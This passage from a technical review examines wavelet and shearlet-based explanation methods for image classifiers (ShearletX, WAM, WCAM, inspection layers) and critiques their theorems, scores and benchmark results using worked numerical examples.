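Shearlets can represent long edges with fewer coefficients than wavelets, so a shearlet mask can keep edges sharper with the same number of coefficients. A wavelet is about as long as it is wide, so covering a long edge takes a row of them. A shearlet becomes longer relative to its width at finer scales, and the transform includes shearlets at many angles. At scale a, a shearlet's width is proportional to a and its length to √a. Taking the image's width as 1, a shearlet at a = 1/64 is roughly 1/64 wide and 1/8 long. About eight of these at the right angle can cover an edge that crosses the whole image, compared with about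 64 wavelets of the same width.

The shearlet transform, however, is highly redundant. A 256 by 256 image has 49 shearlet coefficients at every pixel position, about 3.2 million in total, compared with 65,536 wavelet coefficients. An edge appears in many overlapping coefficients, so individual mask values mean even less than in CartoonX, and the result has to be read as a picture.

Kolek and colleagues used λ₁ = 1 for both new methods, with λ₂ = 2 for ShearletX and λ₂ = 10 for WaveletX. These weights presumably apply to averages, because if they applied to sums, the penalty for keeping one coefficient would equal the largest possible gain in probability.

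This affects the comparison with CartoonX, in which WaveletX and ShearletX give much clearer pictures. The CartoonX pictures came from running WaveletX with λ₂ set to zero. If λ₁ applies to an average, the penalty on the mask was far below the 20 to 80 used in the original CartoonX experiments, although the objectives are not identical. The comparison isolates the effect of the spatial penalty well, but it may exaggerate how blurry CartoonX is at its usual settings.

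### How a mask can draw an object that was not there

A mask can add shapes to an image as well as simplify it. For example, a pixel mask can draw a barn or a cat on a photograph of a plain white wall by darkening selected pixels. If the drawing raises the classifier's score, optimising the mask for that score can produce it, and the explanation then shows evidence that was never in the photograph.

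Fong and Vedaldi (2017) encountered this problem in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, which introduced the search for explanation masks. They looked for the smallest deletion that would make a network miss an object. For a photograph of a cup, the mask added structured swirls along the rim. In another image, it put sharp artificial shapes in the sky instead of deleting the pole it was supposed to remove.

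Wagner, Köhler and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, searched for a pixel mask that would explain the class "limousine" in a photograph of an agama, a kind of lizard. They found one when the search had no protection against false evidence.

The usual remedy is to make the mask smooth, so that it can't contain fine lines. Fong and Vedaldi optimised a mask of 28 by 28 values and enlarged it to the size of the image. They also penalised abrupt changes in the mask and shifted it slightly at random during the search. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, fixed the mask's area, then searched for the smooth mask of that area that gave the highest class score.

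Smooth masks avoid most false edges, but they can't separate patterns that lie close together. In a photograph of a child playing a harp, a smooth mask that keeps the strings also keeps the hands. Wavelet and shearlet masks protect against false edges differently. They multiply the image's coefficients, which can remove detail but can't simply create it where there is none. On the plain white wall, all the detail coefficients are zero, so they stay zero whatever the mask values.

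Kolek and colleagues describe ShearletX as the first mask method to separate fine patterns without producing artefacts, but they overlook the work of Wagner and colleagues, whose masks treat every pixel separately and need no smoothing. To prevent artefacts, Wagner and colleagues let a neuron respond to the explanation only if it also responded to the original image, and no more strongly. With this rule, the search for a limousine in the lizard photograph failed. Kolek and colleagues do not compare ShearletX with this method or report a similar search for a wrong class.

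### Does masking really create no new edges?

Kolek and colleagues support the idea with a theorem about continuous images, which have unlimited resolution. At an edge, shearlet coefficients with the matching tilt shrink slowly as the scale a becomes finer. Where the image is smooth in a given direction, they shrink faster than any power of a. Multiplying coefficients by values between 0 and 1 can't make them larger, so it can't create slow decay where it was absent. Every edge in the masked image was therefore already in the original, with the same position and direction.

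The proof has a gap because it assumes that the masked coefficients are also the shearlet coefficients of the masked image. This is true in an orthonormal wavelet basis, where every coefficient can change independently. But shearlets overlap, so an arbitrary set of coefficients usually doesn't correspond to any image, and transforming the rebuilt image gives different coefficients. The conclusion may well still hold, because shearlets with very different positions, directions or scales overlap little, but showing this requires a further argument.

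Kolek and colleagues prove a similar theorem for wavelets. As worded, it covers the Haar wavelet, but it fails in that case. Removing one Haar coefficient from a smooth brightness ramp leaves a jump, because the Haar wavelet has jumps. The theorem therefore requires a sufficiently smooth mother wavelet. The CartoonX experiments use a Daubechies wavelet, and explanations computed with the Haar wavelet contained large square blocks.

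For example, the signal (1, 2, 3, 4) rises by 1 at every step. If a mask removes only its two fine Haar coefficients, the signal becomes (1.5, 1.5, 3.5, 3.5), which is flat except for a jump of 2 in the middle. An edge detector might find an edge at that jump that it would not find in the original.

The theorem depends on what happens as the scale shrinks towards zero, but a digital image has no detail smaller than a pixel, so no strict boundary separates an edge from a steep gradient. Kolek and colleagues argue that a digital image approximates a continuous one better as its resolution rises, and they rely on experiments to show that the theorem roughly holds.

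Even a perfect version of the theorem would not rule out one kind of false evidence. A mask can form a new shape without adding any edges, by keeping some real edges and removing others. The outline of an animal could emerge from a tangle of branches this way. The explanations of misclassified images may have this problem. In one, ShearletX explains a photograph of hangers that the network had labelled as a crab, and Kolek and colleagues write that it exposes the crab in the hangers. All of the edges may come from the photograph, but seeing a crab depends on which edges the mask kept and on knowing the network's label.

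### Two scores for mask explanations

To compare mask methods, Kolek and colleagues devised two scores. The hallucination score measures artificial edges:

hallucination score = edge pixels in the explanation that are not edges in the image ÷ edge pixels in the image

A score of 0.2 means that the artificial edges amount to 20% of the edges in the original image. At a score of about 0.01, very few artificial edges are visible. In the main example, a photograph of a barn, a pixel mask without smoothness constraints produced an artificial barn and had a very high score.

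A low score only means that the explanation adds few edges, so a completely black picture would score a perfect zero. The score also can't detect a false shape made of real edges, and it could count a real edge as artificial if masking moved it by a pixel.

The conciseness-preciseness score, or CP score, rewards explanations that preserve the prediction with little information:

CP = share of the class probability retained ÷ share of the image's information retained

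An explanation that retains 90% of the probability with 10% of the information scores 9. Kolek and colleagues measure information in three ways. The first adds up the absolute values of the coefficients in the method's own representation: pixels, wavelets or shearlets. The second adds up absolute pixel values for every method. The third uses entropy to estimate the effective number of coefficients, which is 100 when the energy is spread equally over 100 coefficients and close to 1 when one coefficient has nearly all of it.

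The score divides retained probability by retained information, so it can favour an explanation that no longer preserves the prediction. Suppose one picture keeps the full probability with 20% of the information, and another keeps a tenth of the probability with 1% of the information. The first scores 5 and the second scores 10, although the second no longer contains enough for the classifier to give its original answer. Reporting probability and information separately would avoid this problem.

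The scores are also close to what ShearletX optimises. Its objective raises the class probability, the numerator of the CP ratio, and its spatial penalty lowers the sum of the pixel values, one of the measures used for the denominator. The edge detector behind the hallucination score also uses shearlets. Kolek and colleagues chose it because it found edges more reliably than the widely used Canny detector. These similarities don't make the scores wrong, but a good result for ShearletX partly reflects successful optimisation.

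### The comparison on 500 photographs

Kolek and colleagues calculated both scores for 500 random ImageNet photographs, with ResNet18 as the classifier. The smooth pixel masks had an area of 20% of the image. The results appear as scatter plots with the averages marked, so they show the order of the methods more clearly than the size of the differences:

| Method | Artificial edges | CP scores |
|---|---|---|
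| Pixel mask without smoothness constraints | Very many | Highest of all with the entropy measure |
| Smooth pixel mask | Almost none | Below ShearletX on all three measures |
| WaveletX | Few, but more than smooth pixel masks | Below ShearletX on all three measures |
| ShearletX | Few, slightly fewer than WaveletX | Highest or near the top on all three measures |

Smooth pixel masks avoid artificial edges best, as their design would suggest. ShearletX and WaveletX had moderately higher hallucination scores on average, but their worst cases were still far better than those of unconstrained pixel masks. This supports the claim that masking wavelet or shearlet coefficients creates few new edges in practice, despite the gaps in the theory.

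The unconstrained masks show why neither score is enough alone. They scored best on the entropy version of the CP score because an artificial drawing can produce a high class probability from very few pixels. Kolek and colleagues rule these masks out because of their artificial edges.

ShearletX's advantage over smooth pixel masks on the CP score depends partly on the smooth masks' fixed area. A smooth mask that keeps 20% of an evenly lit image retains about 20% of its pixel total, so its score is only about 5 even if it retains the full class probability. ShearletX, by contrast, can keep as little of the image as its objective allows. Kolek and colleagues repeated the comparison with areas of 5% and 10%, and with MobileNetV3-Small in place of ResNet18. ShearletX kept its advantage, so the 20% setting alone doesn't explain it.

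ShearletX raises the class probability as far as it can, whereas CartoonX tries to keep the classifier's output unchanged. A masked image can score higher for a class than the full photograph, even when the mask is smooth. In an example from Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi, about 15% of a porcupine photograph scored higher than the whole picture. When a prediction is uncertain, a mask that raises the probability shows the parts of the image that best support the class, but it may remove the parts that made the prediction uncertain.

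A photograph of a child playing a harp shows what the finer masks add. ShearletX kept the harp and removed the child, while six other methods did not separate the two effectively. Kolek and colleagues reasonably conclude that the network can recognise a harp without a player, but the child might still have raised the score in the original photograph.

### Why noise and not inpainting?

All these masks must replace the content they remove. Filling the gap with noise makes the test images look unlike any photograph. *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (Chang, Creager and colleagues, 2018) instead uses inpainting, in which a generative network fills the gap with plausible content. In one of its examples, the explanation for a photograph of a fish highlights part of the net around it, which an earlier method had missed.

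Kolek and colleagues rejected inpainting for CartoonX because the generative network has its own biases. The ShearletX paper gives the same reason. If the network always painted a car when given a traffic light, a mask could keep the traffic light and delete the car, and the classifier would still predict "car" because the inpainting network had put one back. The explanation would then suggest that the classifier recognises cars by traffic lights, even though the classifier had been shown a car.

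Noise avoids this confusion, since random coefficients are very unlikely to form a car, but it produces unnatural images. In their more general work on rate-distortion explanations, Kolek and colleagues warn that a classifier's behaviour on unnatural images may be a poor guide to its behaviour on real ones, because it was not trained on such images. They recommend inpainting to keep the test images realistic. Matching the noise to each scale gives the images a realistic amount of coarse and fine variation, but not the structure of a photograph.

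An explanation shows what is enough for the classifier when the rest of the scene is replaced, either with meaningless noise or, in inpainting, with content that another network predicts is likely. Running both on the same photograph would show which parts of an explanation depend on the replacement. Kolek and colleagues left inpainting with CartoonX to future work, and the experiments with ShearletX use only noise.

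## How can every wavelet coefficient be given a score?

The Wavelet Attribution Method (WAM) scores every wavelet coefficient using the classifier's gradient. Its simplest version takes one forward and one backward pass, whereas CartoonX needs 2,000 rounds of optimisation to explain one photograph. CartoonX's mask values also do not divide the prediction among the coefficients. Kasmi and colleagues apply WAM to sound and three-dimensional scans as well as photographs, because the wavelet transform works in any number of dimensions.

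### Three versions of the score

WAM treats the classifier as a function of the wavelet coefficients z, from which the inverse transform W⁻¹ rebuilds the image x. It computes the derivative of the class score f with respect to each coefficient, and the plain version takes the absolute value:

plain score of coefficient i = |∂f(W⁻¹(z)) / ∂zᵢ|

This is the wavelet counterpart of the heatmap from Simonyan and colleagues.

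A deep network's gradient can differ sharply between two images that look the same, which makes the plain map noisy. The smoothed version averages the gradient over n copies of the image, each with different random noise δₖ added to its pixels. The idea comes from SmoothGrad, a pixel method.

smoothed score of coefficient i = (1/n) Σ ∂f/∂zᵢ, computed at W(x + δₖ) for k = 1 to n

The integrated version applies integrated gradients to the coefficients, starting from a baseline z′ that is usually zero everywhere:

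integrated score of coefficient i = (zᵢ − z′ᵢ) × (average of ∂f/∂zᵢ between z′ and z)

For a photograph of an elephant, WAM highlights the trunk and ears at several scales. The fine scales show the texture of the skin, the middle scales show the contours, and the coarse scales show the broad edges.

Kasmi and colleagues recommend the smoothed version for finding the important places within a scale and the integrated version for comparing scales. Much of the difference probably comes from the factor zᵢ. A photograph's coarse coefficients are usually much larger than its fine ones, so multiplying by zᵢ raises the scores of coarse scales. The integrated score therefore measures contribution, and its totals can reasonably be compared across scales. Without this factor, the smoothed score measures sensitivity and can be high in a clear sky, where the photograph has no detail but adding some would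 change the prediction.

The two versions can also differ in sign. Suppose the class score is z(2 − z) for a coefficient z that equals 1.5. The derivative is −1, so slightly more of this detail would lower the class score. But the average derivative from 0 to 1.5 is +0.5, so the integrated score is +0.75. The detail raised the class score overall, although a smaller amount would have raised it more.

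The smoothed version also depends on the strength of the noise. Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025), in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, analysed this effect for pixel methods. Taking a gradient amplifies rapid oscillations in the network's output, while averaging over noisy copies suppresses them. For squared gradients with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, the combined weight at frequency ω is

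ω² · e^(−8π²σ²ω²)

This weight is largest at ω = 1/(2√2·πσ), so doubling σ halves the frequency the explanation emphasises. As in Luo's thesis, these are frequencies of the network's function, not of the image. Mehrpanah and colleagues prove that two noise levels can give contradictory explanations of the same prediction. WAM averages the gradients without squaring them, but the noise suppresses rapid oscillations in the same way, so smoothed maps should be compared only at the same noise level.

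Adding independent noise of equal strength to every pixel adds noise of equal strength to every orthonormal wavelet coefficient. This noise can therefore obscure the fine detail, but CartoonX avoids this by matching its noise to each scale.

### The pixel gradient already contains the answer

The inverse wavelet transform adds up waveforms, each multiplied by its coefficient:

x = z₁ψ₁ + z₂ψ₂ + z₃ψ₃ + …

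Raising zᵢ slightly adds a little of the waveform ψᵢ to the image. The effect on the class score is the sum of the effects at each pixel p:

∂f/∂zᵢ = Σ (∂f/∂xₚ) · ψᵢ(p)

With an orthonormal wavelet, this is the same sum that computes the wavelet coefficients of an image, with the pixel gradient in place of the image. The gradient with respect to the coefficients is therefore the wavelet transform of the signed pixel gradient, as Krishnamachari and colleagues proved for the Fourier transform. Anyone who has saved the pixel gradient can compute the plain WAM map without running the classifier again. The inverse transform turns the signed coefficient gradient back into the pixel gradient.

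The wavelet transform therefore adds no information about the model. The pixel heatmap loses information because it takes absolute values and shows each pixel separately. Here are three linear models of four pixels:

| Model | Pixel gradient | Pixel heatmap | Haar gradient: approximation, coarse detail, two fine details |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2, 0, 0, 0 |
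| x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄ | 1, 1, −1, −1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 2, 0, 0 |
| x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − x₄ | 1, −1, 1, −1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, √2, √2 |

The first model measures brightness, the second measures coarse contrast, and the third measures fine contrast. Their heatmaps are identical, but their Haar scores separate them completely. The signed pixel gradients also separate them, though nobody could find such patterns by looking at the signs in a photograph with 50,000 pixels.

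Plain WAM also loses information, because it takes absolute values. The model x₁ − x₂ − x₃ + x₄ has fine Haar gradients of √2 and −√2. Its plain WAM map is the same as the third model's, although the two models respond to the second pair of pixels in opposite ways.

The same relation holds for the smoothed version, because averaging the gradients before or after transforming them gives the same result. It also holds, with a small change, for the biorthogonal wavelets that Kasmi and colleagues try. These wavelets use one set of waveforms to analyse an image and another to rebuild it, so the coefficient gradient is a slightly different transform of the pixel gradient, but one can still convert it back.

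The gradient behind the usual pixel heatmap contains everything that WAM uses. Kasmi and colleagues argue that the pixel domain is poorly suited to showing what a model responds to in an image, which is a fair criticism of the heatmap, though not of the gradient.

### Adding up the scores in a scale

To measure how much a scale contributes, one adds up the integrated scores of all its coefficients. With a baseline of zero, this sum has a simple meaning. Let ḡ be the pixel gradient averaged along the path from the baseline to the image. The inverse transform is linear, so a straight path through the coefficients is also a straight path through the pixels, and ḡ is the same average gradient that ordinary integrated gradients uses. The integrated score of coefficient i is zᵢ times the inner product of ψᵢ and ḡ. (An inner product multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds up the results.) Summing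 over the coefficients in scale j gives

score of scale j = Σ zᵢ ⟨ψᵢ, ḡ⟩ = ⟨Σ zᵢψᵢ, ḡ⟩ = ⟨xⱼ, ḡ⟩

where xⱼ is the part of the image that the scale's coefficients rebuild on their own. With a nonzero baseline, xⱼ is that scale's part of the difference between the image and the baseline.

For example, take the signal (8, 4, 2, 2) and the model f = 2x₁ + x₂ − x₃, which returns 18. The gradient is (2, 1, −1, 0) everywhere. The Haar transform splits the signal into three parts:

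| Part of the signal | Pixel values | Inner product with the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Approximation | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 8 |
| Coarse detail | 2, 2, −2, −2 | 8 |
| Fine detail | 2, −2, 0, 0 | 2 |
| Whole signal | 8, 4, 2, 2 | 18 |

Integrated gradients over the pixels are (16, 4, −2, 0), which also add up to 18. Both explanations combine the same signal with the same gradient and differ only in how they group the products. A program that computes integrated gradients for pixels can therefore produce the scale totals with little extra computation, by splitting the image into scales and taking the inner product of each with the gradient.

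This identity requires signed scores. If one adds absolute values instead, details that push the class score in opposite directions no longer cancel, and the total is not the scale's contribution. A scale's total also depends on how many coefficients it has. The finest scale contains three quarters of an image's coefficients, so it would get 75% of the total even if every coefficient had the same score.

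Kasmi and colleagues used the integrated version to compare an ordinary ResNet with three adversarially trained ones. They explained 1,000 ImageNet predictions, normalised each explanation and averaged the importance of each scale. The ordinary network relied more on fine scales and the robust networks more on coarse ones. This agrees with the Fourier studies, and the comparison required no filtered images.

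The comparison between networks is more reliable than the profile of any one network. The integrated score includes the size of the coefficient, so coarse scales can score highly simply because photographs have large coarse coefficients. Kasmi and colleagues observe that networks with random weights also favour coarse scales and attribute this to a natural bias of networks towards low frequencies, but the spectrum of photographs may explain part of it. Like the I-ASIDE profiles, these profiles are normalised, so they show only relative shares.

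### Completeness does not need a smooth wavelet

Kasmi and colleagues prove that integrated WAM scores are complete, like integrated gradients over pixels, if the inverse wavelet transform is differentiable. They add that this requires a smooth mother wavelet, such as a Daubechies wavelet, and excludes Haar.

The proof is correct, but the added condition is unnecessary. The proof requires derivatives with respect to the coefficients, and the image changes smoothly with each coefficient even if the wavelet itself jumps, as the Haar wavelet does from +1 to −1. Doubling zᵢ doubles the amount of ψᵢ in the image. For a digital image, the inverse transform is multiplication by a fixed matrix, which is differentiable everywhere. The Haar scores in the example above, 8, 8 and 2, add up to the model's output of 18, as completeness requires.

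In practice, completeness requires the classifier to be well behaved along the path, as networks built from the usual layers are. A computer also has to replace the integral with a finite sum, so the scores add up only approximately for a nonlinear network.

### Which mother wavelet?

The choice of mother wavelet changes what a coefficient represents. Kasmi and colleagues suggest Haar for sharp edges and grid-like structures, Daubechies wavelets for smooth patterns and fine texture, and biorthogonal wavelets for curves and contours. They consider how important a given scale is at a given place to be independent of this choice.

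Wavelet scores can only roughly show how much each scale contributes, because the result depends on the wavelet. For the steady ramp (1, 2, 3, 4), the model f = x₄ − x₁ returns 3. The Haar transform gives a score of 2 to the coarse detail and 0.5 to each of the two fine details, so the fine scale gets a third of the total. Daubechies wavelets other than Haar ignore steady slopes, so in the middle of a longer ramp their fine coefficients are zero and get no credit. Both explanations are correct and complete, even though they give the fine scale different shares.

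Kasmi and colleagues tested the choice of wavelet by removing and inserting coefficients in order of importance. On sound, the results varied slightly with the wavelet, but on images and three-dimensional scans, the results for Haar, Daubechies and biorthogonal wavelets agreed to eight decimal places. This agreement is surprising, because a different wavelet produces different coefficients and usually a different order of removal. It would be worth checking that the software really switched wavelets.

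### Scores without gradients

WAM needs the network's gradients, which someone who uses a classifier through an online service does not have. The earlier Wavelet sCale Attribution Method (WCAM), which Kasmi, Dubus and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Assessment of the Reliablity of a Model's Decision*, needs only the classifier's outputs. It randomly weakens parts of the wavelet transform and measures how much the output varies.

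The method groups the coefficients into cells because scoring each one would take too long. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, it lays a grid of 28 by 28 cells over the packed display of wavelet arrays, so each of the 784 cells covers 8 by 8 coefficients. It then proceeds as follows:

1. Fill two sets of N masks, A and B, with values between 0 and 1. The values come from a quasi-random sequence, which covers the range of possibilities more evenly than ordinary random numbers.
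2. For each cell k, make a third set C by copying the masks in A and replacing only the value for cell k with its value in B.
3. Multiply the image's wavelet coefficients by each mask, using the same mask for all colour channels. Rebuild the images and run the classifier on them.
4. Compare the outputs for A and C, which differ only in cell k, and calculate the cell's total Sobol index.

The index is

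total Sobol index of cell k = [Σ (f(Aⱼ) − f(Cⱼ))² ÷ 2N] ÷ V

where the sum runs over the N masks and V is the variance of the output over the masks in A. The index estimates the share of this variance that involves cell k, either alone or in combination with other cells.

In the two-band example from the discussion of Shapley values, the score is 0 with no bands, 2 with only the low band, 0.5 with only the high band and 4 with both. If each band is present half the time, independently of the other, the variance of the score is about 2.42. The low band alone accounts for 78% of this variance, the high band alone for 16%, and their interaction for 6%. Each band's total index includes the interaction, so the total is 84% for the low band and 22% for the high band.

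These shares add up to 106% because each band's share includes the whole interaction. They also exaggerate differences between features, since variance grows with the square of an effect. The Shapley values of 2.75 and 1.25 give the low band about twice as much credit as the high band, while the total Sobol indices give it almost four times as much. Variance is never negative, so a cell that counts against the class can score as high as one that supports it.

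A and B require N runs of the classifier each, and every cell requires another N, so K cells take N(K + 2) runs. With the default of N = 8, explaining one image takes 8 × (784 + 2) = 6,288 runs. Kasmi and colleagues tried between 2 and 32 masks and judged 8 enough for consistent maps. Each cell's index is computed from eight comparisons, so the score of a single cell is less reliable than the total for a scale.

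The cells also limit how precisely the method can locate a detail. With the Haar wavelet, a cell at the finest scale covers 16 by 16 pixels, and a cell at the next scale covers 32 by 32. At the third scale, the edge between two wavelet arrays falls in the middle of a cell, so some cells mix different kinds of coefficient.

For a photograph of a fox, WCAM highlighted the ear at two scales, with details of 1 to 2 pixels, such as the fur, and details of 2 to 4 pixels, which describe its shape. For the hind leg, only details of 4 to 8 pixels mattered. Adding up the indices of all scales at each location gives an ordinary spatial map, which no longer separates fur from outline.

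Summing the indices by scale showed the same pattern as WAM, with robust networks relying more on coarse scales. The two methods use different arithmetic, so their agreement is useful evidence for this pattern. They are not fully independent, though, because weakening a large coarse coefficient also changes the image more than weakening a small fine one.

The main drawback is the amount of computation, as Kasmi and colleagues acknowledge. If the cells stay the same size, doubling the width and height of an image quadruples their number, so a 448-pixel image would take about 25,000 runs. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (Danese, Lombardi and Di Noia, 2026) reports that WCAM took almost 13 hours on a microscope scan of tissue with more than a billion pixels, while the paper's own method took six seconds. That method blurs regions of the image and subdivides only those where blurring changes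 the prediction. It shows where the evidence is, but gives no scores to wavelet coefficients and so can't show which scale the classifier used.

### Passing relevance through a transform

WAM scores each wavelet coefficient by differentiating through the inverse transform. Vielhaben and colleagues add virtual inspection layers, which are a transform and its inverse placed in front of the trained network, so that other attribution methods can also pass scores back through the inverse transform.

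Vielhaben and colleagues mainly use layer-wise relevance propagation. This method divides the network's output among the neurons of the layer below, in proportion to what each neuron contributed, and repeats this step down to the input. The inverse transform is one more layer, in which each pixel is a sum of contributions from waves or wavelets.

For the signal (7, 3, 5, 5) and the model x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − x₄, the pixel relevances are (7, −3, 5, −5). In the Haar basis, the first pixel's value of 7 is the sum of 5 from the approximation and 2 from a fine detail, so its relevance of 7 splits into 5 and 2. The second pixel's value is 5 − 2 = 3, so its relevance of −3 splits into −5 and 2. The last two pixels consist only of the approximation, so their relevances of 5 and −5 go entirely to it. The total is 5 − 5 + 5 − 5 = 0 for the approximation and 2 + 2 = 4 for the fine detail, which matches the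 scores from gradient times input.

In general, a wave or wavelet k receives

Rₖ = Σ (part of pixel n that comes from k) × Rₙ / xₙ

where Rₙ is the relevance of pixel n and xₙ its value. The parts of each pixel add up to xₙ, so the total relevance stays the same.

The division is undefined where a pixel is zero, so Vielhaben and colleagues define 0/0 as 0 and, in practice, add a small constant to the denominator. The resulting scores can be wrong even though their total is right. For example, given the signal (2, 0, 2, 0), the same model outputs 4, and the pixel relevance is (2, 0, 2, 0). The signal is the sum of a mean of 1 and the highest-frequency wave with a strength of 1. Since the model ignores the mean, the wave should get all 4. But the ratios Rₙ/xₙ are (1, 0, 1, 0) instead of the true gradient (1, −1, 1, −1), so the formula gives 2 to the mean and 2 to the wave.

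The error arises because a pixel with a value of zero contributes nothing, while the waves that cancel out there may each contribute a lot. An implementation can avoid this by passing on the factor that multiplies xₙ in the relevance, instead of multiplying by xₙ and then dividing by it. Exact zeros are rare in photographs but common in images with blank backgrounds.

Vielhaben and colleagues also insert a short-time Fourier transform, which cuts a signal into windows and transforms each one separately. It gives frequency and location, but all its windows have the same width, while wavelets get narrower for finer detail. If the windows are rectangular and do not overlap, the relevance in each window equals the total relevance of its samples.

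Similarly, in a three-scale Haar transform, all the coefficients that describe a block of 8 by 8 pixels together rebuild exactly that block, so their integrated scores add up to the integrated gradients of its 64 pixels. A reader can therefore check a Haar map against a pixel map block by block. Smoother wavelets extend into neighbouring blocks, so their totals match only approximately.

Inspection layers also make it possible to compare networks that take different kinds of input. *XAI-based Comparison of Input Representations for Audio Event Classification* (Frommholz, Seipel and colleagues, 2023) compares two classifiers of city sounds, one using the raw waveform and the other a spectrogram, a chart of frequency over time. They classified car horns with similar accuracy (87% and 85%), but the most relevant frequencies were around 790 Hz for the waveform network and 200 Hz for the spectrogram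 network. The same approach could compare an image classifier that takes pixels with one that takes wavelet coefficients.

### Integrated gradients in any domain

The general idea is older than both WAM and inspection layers. In *Transformation Importance with Applications to Cosmology*, Singh, Ha and colleagues (2020) proposed applying any attribution method to f(T⁻¹(z)), where T is a Fourier, wavelet or other invertible transform. They used it on a network that estimates the density of matter in the universe from simulated mass maps. The network relied most on middle frequencies, which correspond to structures the size of galaxy clusters. This made physical sense and suggested that the network was not relying on the simulation's flaws at the finest scales.

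Cross-domain integrated gradients, from Kechris and colleagues, works out this idea for integrated gradients. With a Haar or other real-valued wavelet transform, it is the same as the integrated version of WAM. Its main addition is a formula for complex coefficients. A Fourier coefficient z = p + iq contains two real numbers, the amounts of a cosine wave and a sine wave with the same frequency. Its score is

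(p − p′) × (average of ∂f/∂p) + (q − q′) × (average of ∂f/∂q)

where p′ and q′ are the baseline values and the averages run along the path from the baseline. Adding the two products gives each frequency one real score. The score does not depend on where one places the origin of the image, although p and q do.

Software usually computes a single complex derivative, ∂f/∂z = ½(∂f/∂p − i·∂f/∂q). Multiplying it by z − z′, taking the real part and doubling the result gives the same formula. PyTorch and TensorFlow return the complex conjugate of this derivative, so a program must first reverse the sign of its imaginary part.

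Kechris and colleagues show that, for the Fourier transform, their method is equivalent to placing an inspection layer under ordinary integrated gradients. The formula in their proof divides by the difference between the input and the baseline, so the equivalence fails where that difference is zero. Their algorithm avoids this problem by differentiating with respect to the coefficients directly.

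The method also covers nonlinear transforms such as the complex cepstrum, which takes the logarithm of the Fourier transform and then transforms it back. Completeness still holds, because the total depends only on the two ends of the path. But a straight path through the transformed features is a curve through the pixels, so one can no longer calculate the scores from the gradients of an ordinary pixel explanation. The usual baseline, a black image, has no cepstrum because the logarithm of zero is undefined, and a cepstrum of zeros corresponds to a single bright point.

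Attribution only requires a formula that rebuilds the image from its coefficients, so every coefficient of a redundant transform, such as the shearlet transform, can have a score. But a redundant transform has more than one such formula, and the scores of individual coefficients can depend on which one is used, even though the image and the total score stay the same.

Coefficients also allow baselines that would be hard to define for single pixels. Kechris and colleagues suggest removing chosen components from the input and using the result as the baseline. For an image, one could keep the approximation coefficients and set all the detail coefficients to zero, which gives a blurred copy. The approximation coefficients would then score exactly zero, and the detail coefficients would share the difference between the outputs for the sharp and blurred images. In the two-band example, the high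 band would get 4 − 2 = 2 instead of its Shapley value of 1.25, because the baseline already contains the low band.

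## Are these explanations faithful to the model?

An explanation is faithful if it describes what the model does. If a wavelet map marks fine fur as important in a photograph of a fox, the classifier's output should depend on the fur. Nobody knows the true importance of each feature in a trained network, so researchers change the features that an explanation ranks highly and measure how the output changes. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the tests in use are not equivalent. One checks whether the attributions add up to the model's output, and methods built to satisfy completeness, such as the integrated version of WAM, pass it trivially.

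### Insertion, deletion and μ-Fidelity

The deletion test removes features in order of attributed importance and records the class probability after each step. The deletion score is the area under this curve, so lower is better. The insertion test starts from a baseline, such as a blank image, and adds the features in the same order. A high insertion score means the probability rises early.

Kasmi and colleagues subtract the deletion score from the insertion score and call the result faithfulness. In the two-band example from the discussion of Shapley values, ranking the low band first gives an insertion curve of 0, 2, 4 and a deletion curve of 4, 0.5, 0. The areas under these curves are 2 and 1.25, so the faithfulness is 0.75. Ranking the high band first gives a faithfulness of −0.75.

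Inserting features in one order produces the same images as deleting them in the reverse order. The insertion and deletion results for a random order therefore cancel, giving a score of zero on average in any basis, as long as both tests use the same baseline and evenly spaced steps.

μ-Fidelity works differently. It picks random groups of features, adds up the attributions in each group and sets the group to the baseline. The score is the correlation between these sums and the resulting drops in probability. Random attributions should score close to zero.

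### WAM's results on ImageNet

Kasmi and colleagues tested WAM on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with four networks: ResNet-18, EfficientNet, ConvNeXt and DeiT, a small vision transformer. These are the averages over the four networks:

| Method | Insertion | Deletion | Insertion minus deletion | μ-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAM, smoothed | 0.539 | 0.153 | 0.386 | 0.213 |
| WAM, integrated | 0.473 | 0.099 | 0.373 | 0.171 |
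| Grad-CAM | 0.406 | 0.299 | 0.107 | 0.164 |
| Plain pixel gradient | 0.214 | 0.189 | 0.025 | 0.179 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.149 | 0.140 | 0.009 | 0.222 |
| Pixel integrated gradients | 0.150 | 0.149 | 0.001 | 0.228 |

Grad-CAM is a pixel method that uses the activity of a late layer in the network to mark broad regions. Both versions of WAM score much higher than Grad-CAM on insertion minus deletion, mostly because their insertion scores are high. The smoothed version of WAM has a slightly worse average deletion score than SmoothGrad and pixel integrated gradients, although Kasmi and colleagues write that WAM systematically outperforms the other methods on both insertion and deletion.

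μ-Fidelity gives a very different order. Pixel integrated gradients come first, and the integrated version of WAM is near the bottom.

The paper labels the two WAM versions inconsistently. Its comparison with newer methods lists the smoothed version's ResNet results under the integrated version's name, and its main table swaps the two versions' insertion scores for EfficientNet. This report uses the full appendix table, where the arithmetic is correct. For example, the integrated version's EfficientNet scores give 0.419 − 0.049 = 0.370, as reported. The comparison with newer methods also lists a μ-Fidelity of 1.151 for one of those methods, which is impossible because μ-Fidelity is a correlation and cannot exceed 1.

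Averaging over networks can mislead too. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) warns that insertion and deletion curves from different models are not directly comparable if the models' probabilities are calibrated differently. But WAM's lead doesn't depend on the averaging, because both versions come first on insertion minus deletion in each of the four networks.

### Wavelet coefficients against pixels

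The benchmark inserts wavelet coefficients for WAM and pixels for the other methods. A few hundred wavelet coefficients can form a blurred but complete picture, which a few hundred pixels cannot. For example, in the signal (6, 4, 6, 4), the largest Haar coefficient holds 96% of the energy (the sum of the squared values), while the largest pixel holds 35%.

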